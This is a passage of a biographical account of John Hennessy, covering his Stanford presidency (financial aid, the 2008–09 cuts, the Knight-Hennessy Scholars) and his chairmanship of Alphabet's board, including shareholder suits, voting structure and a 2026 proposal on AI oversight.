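Hennessy told the Daily that financial aid was his most important achievement. Stanford considered American applicants without regard to their ability to pay, then set each family's bill according to its means. He and Etchemendy made the rules simpler and more generous. From 2008, parents earning less than $100,000 a year paid no tuition, and those earning less than $60,000 also paid nothing for room and board. In 2015 Stanford raised the two limits to $125,000 and $65,000. These limits applied to families with typical assets, and students still contributed from their own earnings.

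Hennessy said he supported financial aid because he saw admission regardless of wealth as part of the founders' plan for the university and worried about how rising prices affected families whose wages had stalled. The Stanford Challenge raised more than $250 million for need-based undergraduate scholarships.

In the class that entered in 2015, 47% of students received need-based aid, and their Stanford scholarships averaged more than $43,000. The Daily reported that the average student on aid paid $17,952 in 2013–14, less than the year before, although the published price had gone up.

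The policy could help only admitted students. Stanford accepted 5.05% of 42,487 applicants in 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford University President John L. Hennessy to leave office next year* (2015), or about 2,150 people. The policy made Stanford much cheaper for this small group but did little about the cost of college elsewhere, which Hennessy blamed partly on falling state subsidies for public universities.

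### The 2008–09 cuts

Stanford's endowment, the invested capital from which the university spends a small part each year, fell from $17.2 billion to $12.6 billion between August 2008 and August 2009. The loss was about 27%, compared with 7% in its worst previous year. About $1 billion of it came from a fund meant to be a buffer against emergencies.

Many people on campus thought the trouble would pass and wanted Stanford to draw more heavily on the endowment until it did. Hennessy rejected both that idea and the option of spreading small cuts over five to seven years. He had been through layoffs at MIPS and had concluded that people recover sooner from one large cut than from a long series of small ones.

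Stanford reduced its operating budget by an estimated $300 million over two years. It eliminated almost 500 staff positions through layoffs and early retirement, stopped raises, restricted hiring, and put some construction on hold. Hennessy and Etchemendy each took a 10% pay cut, and the deans and other senior officers agreed to 5% cuts.

They did not cut student aid. This cost more than Hennessy had expected, because families had lost money too and more students qualified for help. The aid bill rose by about 10%, and the extra demand faded only around 2015. They did cut other parts of undergraduate education, including summer research and a programme of small classes for second-year students. These cuts badly shook John Bravman, the vice provost in charge of undergraduate education.

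Hennessy said that Stanford was back to normal two years after the crisis, and Etchemendy said that it was hiring professors while other universities were still cutting. Almost all the evidence for this comes from people who made or carried out the decision. Stock markets also began to recover in March 2009, which helped Stanford regardless of what it did. A slower approach might have saved some of the 500 jobs, but nobody knew in late 2008 how long the slump would last. A university that had spent down its endowment would also have had less invested when prices rose.

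Patterson's interview credits Hennessy with making cuts in 2007, ahead of the downturn. The alumni magazine's more detailed account does not support this. It places the first talk of pay cuts in late autumn 2008 and the main reductions in the budgets for 2009–10 and 2010–11. Stanford acted quickly compared with other universities, but not before the crash.

### The New York campus

In 2011 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, invited universities to compete to build an applied science campus, and offered city land and up to $100 million for infrastructure. Stanford proposed a $2.5 billion campus on Roosevelt Island, in the East River. The proposal fit Hennessy's belief that Stanford's mix of research and start-ups could work elsewhere. It also offered Stanford room to grow, which county limits on development made difficult at home.

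Stanford withdrew its bid on 16 December 2011, during negotiations with the city. Three days later Bloomberg chose Cornell and its Israeli partner, the Technion. Hennessy later described the withdrawal as one of the decisions that had taken courage, and said that the negotiations had come into conflict with Stanford's core values. Cornell, another leading university, did accept a deal, though its main campus is in New York State and it had more to gain from a campus in the city. The bid took up Stanford staff time and caused some public embarrassment, but withdrawing before signing avoided a commitment lasting decades.

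### "Get Rich U."

In "Get Rich U." (*The New Yorker*, 30 April 2012), Ken Auletta asked whether Stanford had grown too close to Silicon Valley. Professors invested in their students' companies, which could give them a financial reason to favour some students or encourage them to leave. Hennessy, the president, sat on the boards of Cisco and, from 2004, Google, and both companies had an interest in Stanford's research and graduates. Auletta quoted critics inside the university, including Debra Satz, a senior associate dean, and Philippe Buc, a former history professor.

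He also worried about the effect on education. The Stanford Review's *Is Stanford Detracting From its Sole Purpose* (2012) summarised his concern that the university was trying to engineer wealthy alumni, with the practical focus of its design institute as one sign. A reply in Education Next's *Will Stanford Join the Digital Learning World* called the article lightweight and said anyone on campus already knew its facts.

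Hennessy answered the criticism in the 2015 interview with Patterson, his co-author and friend. He said that essentially no undergraduates left to start companies, and that the complaint came from a single case. That student was Hennessy's own advisee and had taken his advice to finish his degree, and the student's co-founders had finished theirs too. But Hennessy thought that graduate students who could create a Google or a Yahoo should go and do it.

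Hennessy defended his board seats by saying they made him a better president. Patterson suggested that a president could learn from watching companies handle hard problems, and Hennessy agreed. He said his board work had shown him how badly the crisis would hit the endowment, and that he had copied companies' leadership training so that Stanford would always have at least one good internal candidate for any post.

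This is a reasonable case that the seats were useful, but it does not answer the charge of conflict of interest. A director has a legal duty to the company's shareholders, and a president may have to decide on research contracts, licences or gifts that involve the same company. Stanford allowed professors up to 13 days of outside consulting per quarter and required them to disclose outside financial interests every year, so that it could review any that overlapped with their research or teaching. Such rules reveal conflicts and can limit them, but they permit most of the ties Auletta described. They also work best for people who have a dean above them, whereas the trustees have to judge a president's conflicts.

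Hennessy said that Stanford had done nothing in particular to cause the growth of computer science and had struggled to find enough teachers. His account is plausible, because enrolments rose across the country.

The criticism continued after he left office. Theo Baker, a student journalist who investigated Hennessy's successor, said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that Stanford's relationship with Silicon Valley had no boundaries. Baker credited the relationship with the university's rise but thought it had corrupted some of its values, citing a professor who had made billions by investing in students' companies. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2026) described selling talent as the university's biggest business. These ties go back to the 1950s and earlier, but Hennessy strengthened them and was comfortable with them.

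### The Knight-Hennessy Scholars

Hennessy announced in June 2015 that he would step down the next year. He had been asking himself whether there was one last thing he could do at Stanford, and settled on a graduate scholarship to address what he saw as a shortage of good leaders. Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike and a graduate of Stanford's business school, gave $400 million. When the university announced the programme in February 2016, it had $700 million and expected to reach $750 million, according to the Associated Press' *Stanford creates world's biggest scholars program*. Hennessy became its first director that September.

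The Knight-Hennessy Scholars programme was modelled on the Rhodes scholarship at Oxford. Scholars can study for a degree in any of Stanford's seven schools, with up to three years of funding, and they take part together in leadership workshops and projects. If a doctorate takes longer, the school pays for the remaining years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford launching Knight-Hennessy scholarship to attract top graduates* (2016). Universities were originally meant to nominate their own students, but candidates now apply directly and must also win a place on a Stanford graduate course. The programme has no quotas by region, university or subject.

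Hennessy published *Leading Matters* in 2018, partly as material for the scholars' curriculum. The book sets out ten principles of leadership, such as humility and courage, with stories from his career.

The first class of 51 scholars arrived in autumn 2018. Stanford had planned for 100 a year but has never reached that number. The largest class, in 2024, had 90 scholars (Knight-Hennessy Scholars, *Announcements*), and the next had 84 (Knight-Hennessy Scholars, 2025). The newest class, announced in May 2026, has 87 scholars from 31 countries, and 51% of them hold a non-US passport (Knight-Hennessy Scholars, 2026). It brings the total to 682, an average of about 76 a year.

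The table gives a rough estimate of what the endowment can support each year. It assumes a spending rate of 5%, since universities often spend about that much of an endowment annually, and applies it to the original $750 million, leaving out any growth since.

| | Planned size | Last three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending at 5% | $37.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Scholars funded at once | 300 | 261 |
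| Spending per scholar per year | $125,000 | about $144,000 |

At a more cautious 4%, the last figure would be about $115,000. These sums also have to pay for staff and the leadership programme, so each scholar receives less. But many master's degrees take less than three years, so there are fewer than 261 people to fund. The endowment could probably support somewhat larger classes than Stanford has admitted, though perhaps not 100 a year if most were doctoral students.

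It is too early to tell whether the programme produces unusually good leaders. By June 2024, 274 scholars had completed it, according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars, and most were only a few years into their careers. A fair test would also have to compare them with similar people who did not get the scholarship, because the programme selects applicants who are likely to succeed anyway.

Hennessy gave a student newspaper a mixed account of the Knight-Hennessy scholars' prospects in Desai's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*. Many scholars wanted to start companies, especially in AI or biotechnology. Some who had hoped to go into public service were disappointed, including one whose dream job at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, disappeared. Those interested in climate change had also made less headway than they had expected three or four years earlier. On balance,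 he thought the scholars were going on to do useful work.

In January 2026 the programme named Hennessy's successor as director: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Hennessy was still director when the programme announced its new class in May. Under the plan, Cuéllar would take over that summer, and Hennessy would move to the advisory board and continue to teach and advise scholars.

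## Chairing Alphabet's board since 2018

Hennessy joined Google's board in 2004, the year it went public, and kept the seat through the rest of his Stanford presidency despite criticism of the double role. In April 2007 he became lead independent director, the senior board member from outside management. In January 2018 he became chair of Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. He succeeded Eric Schmidt, who had been Google's chief executive for ten years and then its executive chairman. Unlike Schmidt, Hennessy had not been part of the management that the board oversaw.

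### What the chair can do

A company's board chooses the chief executive, oversees strategy and major risks, and answers to shareholders. The chief executive runs the business. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, "management speaks for the company", while the chair is the board's link to shareholders. Nobody who has worked for Alphabet in the previous three years can become chair unless two-thirds of the disinterested directors agree. In describing the job, Hennessy has also said that the management team leads the company.

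He influences the board mainly by deciding what the directors spend their time on. He develops the board's agendas and leads the sessions that the independent directors hold without managers or founders, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The full board met eight times in 2025.

He also chairs the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, which recommends candidates for the board, reviews whether directors are independent, and evaluates shareholders' proposals. Its only other member is Frances Arnold, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Caltech. For the year to June 2025, Alphabet awarded Hennessy $100,000 in cash and $500,000 in stock units, which was $175,000 more than the standard award for an outside director.

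### The founders' votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares with very different voting rights.

| Class | Shares in April 2026 | Votes per share | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, publicly traded | 5.82 billion | 1 | 41.1% |
| B, held mostly by the founders | 0.84 billion | 10 | 58.9% |
| C, publicly traded | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0% |

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who started Google as graduate students at Stanford, together have 52.7% of Alphabet's votes but own only about 6% of its shares. A director needs a majority of the votes present at the annual meeting, so when they vote together they can elect or defeat any candidate, including Hennessy. They can also block any shareholder proposal. Hennessy's family trust has about one vote in every 690,000.

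The other directors still have a legal duty to all shareholders, and they can refuse to approve something the founders want. But the founders could replace them at the next annual meeting.

Shareholders led by NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked the board in 2026 to move to one vote per share, and suggested a seven-year transition. The board opposed the change, arguing that the existing structure protects Alphabet from short-term pressure and lets it make large, long-term investments. It also cited Hennessy's role as independent chair as one safeguard for other shareholders. That safeguard works better against managers than against the two founders, because Hennessy can question Pichai and organise the directors to replace him, but has no comparable power over the founders, whose votes keep him on the board.

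### The misconduct suits

In October 2018 *The New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, a $90 million exit package in 2014, although the company had found an allegation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. Thousands of employees walked out in protest the following week, and shareholders began to sue in January 2019.

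These were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors or executives on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The Rubin payment came before Hennessy became chair, but he was already lead independent director.

The shareholders and Alphabet settled the California cases through a *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020) in Santa Clara County Superior Court. Alphabet agreed to spend at least $310 million over ten years on diversity and workplace programmes. It also agreed to stop forcing employees to arbitrate harassment disputes privately, and to refuse severance pay to people it dismissed for sexual misconduct.

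Boris Feldman, a lawyer for Alphabet, later told a federal judge that the company had spent nearly all the money in five years, so Alphabet seems to have kept that part of the agreement. Spending it that quickly may also mean that the minimum was low for a company of Alphabet's size, and the total doesn't show whether Alphabet now handles complaints better. The ban on severance pay more directly addresses what went wrong in 2014.

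### A new chief executive

Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Brin stepped down as its president. Sundar Pichai, who had run Google since 2015, became Alphabet's chief executive as well.

Choosing a chief executive is one of a board's most important jobs, and Alphabet's guidelines require its directors to review succession plans at least once a year. But Page and Brin announced Pichai's appointment in a joint letter, and it is unclear how much the other directors shaped the decision. Pichai was the obvious candidate because he already ran the business that brought in nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. Page and Brin kept their board seats and their votes. The handover was orderly, but that is weak evidence about Hennessy's own contribution.

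### The antitrust suit and the new committee

While Hennessy was chair, federal judges ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, and in April 2025 that it had done the same in parts of the online advertising market.

Shareholders had already gone to court over the board's part in this. Two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, filed derivative suits on 3 December 2021, after their lawyers had used shareholders' inspection rights to obtain board papers about the government investigations. The *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) lists Hennessy among twelve individual defendants. The funds accused all twelve of breaching their duties as directors, and made further claims against Page, Brin and Schmidt as controlling shareholders. The court paused the case for about three years while the main antitrust cases continued.

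The two sides filed a settlement on 30 May 2025, so no court decided whether Hennessy or the others had breached their duties. Alphabet would spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. It would also move oversight of risk and compliance from the board's audit committee to a separate committee, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. A group of senior vice-presidents would handle the same issues within management and report to Pichai.

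The D&O Diary (2025), a publication about directors' legal liability, described the deal as apparently one of the largest derivative settlements ever. But Alphabet would spend the $500 million on its own operations. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also pointed out in her *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the figure was a total, and that Alphabet had not promised to spend it on top of its existing budget.

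Lin pressed the point at a hearing on 8 July, recorded in the court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). She said her teenage son would not value a guaranteed allowance of $15 if he had been getting $20 for years. Feldman replied with figures for a project, begun in 2022, to centralise compliance across Alphabet's businesses.

| Year | Spending on the project |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $11 million |
| 2023 | $40 million |
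| 2024 | $78 million |

Spread over ten years, the $500 million settlement works out at $50 million a year, less than Alphabet spent on this one project in 2024. The comparison is rough, since the settlement could cover other kinds of compliance work. Feldman also expected Alphabet to spend the money in much less than ten years, although he did not promise it. Still, the settlement may have added little to what Alphabet would have spent anyway.

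The new board committee is easier to trace to the lawsuit. Feldman told Lin that it was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that the two sides had fought harder over it than over the money. He wanted her to approve the settlement, so he had reason to exaggerate the suit's effect, and he got a date wrong, telling her the funds had sued in 2020. But the order of events supports him. The May settlement papers provided for the committee, Lin gave final approval on 30 September, and Alphabet's board set up the Risk and Compliance Committee in October. Lin thought that government investigations had probably caused most of the other reforms.

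In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Hennessy said the committee reflected the board's commitment to strong oversight and did not mention the lawsuit.

The committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Roger Ferguson, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, chairs it, and the other members are Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The same three make up the Audit Committee, which Ferguson also chairs. Compliance now has its own meetings and written duties, which should help, since the Audit Committee already met thirteen times in 2025. But no new director is overseeing compliance. Lin observed that the funds' central complaint was that insiders had captured the board. She saw real value in the committee as a partial answer, and found it hard to imagine any reform that would address the complaint directly.

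The funds' lawyers asked for $80 million in fees and got $37 million, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Lin had warned them at the hearing that she was reluctant to award so much for work that relied partly on evidence from other cases. She entered final judgment on 22 October 2025, and her court kept the power to enforce the reforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

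### The June 2026 vote

Shareholders re-elected Hennessy on 5 June 2026 with 85.01% of the vote, the lowest share of the ten directors, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). That analysis takes its vote totals from the Form 8-K that Alphabet filed with the US securities regulator on 11 June. The year before, Hennessy received 83.35%, more than Page's 80.87%.

Alphabet does not publish voting results by share class, so his support among other investors can only be estimated. The second row below gives the estimate if Page and Brin voted all their shares for him, and the third gives it if every Class B holder did.

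| Votes included | For Hennessy | Total | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.52 billion | 12.37 billion | 85% |
| Without Page's and Brin's shares | 3.04 billion | 4.89 billion | 62% |
| Without any Class B shares | 2.16 billion | 4.01 billion | 54% |

The totals include abstentions but leave out shares that brokers held without voting instructions. If the founders withheld some of their votes, his support among everyone else was higher than 62%. He probably had a majority among outside investors, but well over a third of their votes went against him.

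The voting results suggest that many investors were holding the governance committee responsible for something. Hennessy and Arnold are its only members, and Arnold had the second-lowest result, 89.94%. The analysis links opposition to directors' length of service, but this does not fit its own figures very well, because Arnold joined only in 2019, while Page and Brin have served since 1998 and each received about 98%.

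The most likely cause is the share structure. Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, generally opposes the chair of the governance committee at a company where some shares carry extra votes with no set end date. Its main competitor, ISS, has a similar policy. The vote on the NorthStar proposal also shows how strongly outside investors feel about the issue. The proposal received 31% of the vote overall, but about 96% excluding Class B votes, by the analysis's estimate. Much of the opposition to Hennessy may therefore be a protest against a system that he has defended but cannot change without the founders.

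### Independence after 22 years

Alphabet's board counts Hennessy as independent under standards that mirror those of the securities regulator and the Nasdaq stock exchange. These standards mainly cover employment, payments and family ties, and set no limit on years of service. The board reviewed the transactions between Alphabet and its directors and found nothing that disqualified him. It also considers his long service an advantage, because he knows the company's problems well and can judge which ones need the directors' attention. The board rejects term limits in its guidelines for the same reason.

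Some other countries have stricter standards for directors' independence. Britain's corporate governance code, for example, treats more than nine years on a board as a possible threat to independence, and Hennessy has served for 22. He also chairs the committee that is partly responsible for monitoring Alphabet's long-serving directors.

Like Hennessy, many of the people he oversees have ties to Stanford. Page, Brin and Pichai all have Stanford degrees, and several other directors advise parts of the university or sit on the board of its hospital system. In April 2026, Alphabet listed Hennessy's Stanford title as Shriram Family Director of the Knight-Hennessy Scholars. K. Ram Shriram is also an Alphabet director.

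Such ties can matter in court. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, a Delaware judge ruled that two Stanford professors had not shown they were independent enough to investigate fellow directors with close links to the university. The test for that special investigation was stricter than the ordinary one, so the ruling does not mean that Hennessy would fail the ordinary test. He meets the formal definition of an independent director, but that definition omits many of the things that might make it hard for him to challenge old colleagues.

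### The proposal on AI oversight

At the same meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal to add AI oversight to the duties in the Audit Committee's charter. The oversight would cover the development and use of AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group, filed the proposal for the United Church of Canada's pension plan.

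While creating the risk committee, the board rewrote the committees' charters in October 2025 and dropped a duty to oversee civil and human rights that had been there since 2020. The proponents objected to this. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) argued that no committee now had a written duty to oversee AI, although Alphabet's capital spending had risen from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, mostly for technical infrastructure. Microsoft and Meta had put such duties in a committee's charter. SHARE also cited a Glass Lewis survey that found 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI to a particular committee.

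The board replied that AI was too central to Alphabet to belong to one committee. It said all the directors discussed AI regularly, while the risk, audit and compensation committees handled the parts that concerned them. It added that broad charters let the committees adapt to new risks, and that the directors already had unusual technical expertise. SHARE answered that spreading the work across four groups made it harder to tell who was accountable, and that a reply to a shareholder proposal was no substitute for a written duty.

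The board is probably right that all its directors need to follow AI closely, but the proposal would not have prevented that, since it asked the committee to bring important matters to the full board. The stronger objection is that the Audit Committee already had a heavy workload, and the board had just moved oversight of other risks away from it.

The proposal received 3.73% of the vote. Assuming Page and Brin voted against it, about 9% of the remaining votes supported it, so it would have failed even if the founders had not voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal had already influenced the company, because Alphabet created the risk committee before the vote. But the court papers show that the antitrust settlement had provided for that committee months earlier, so the proposal can't have been the main reason for it.
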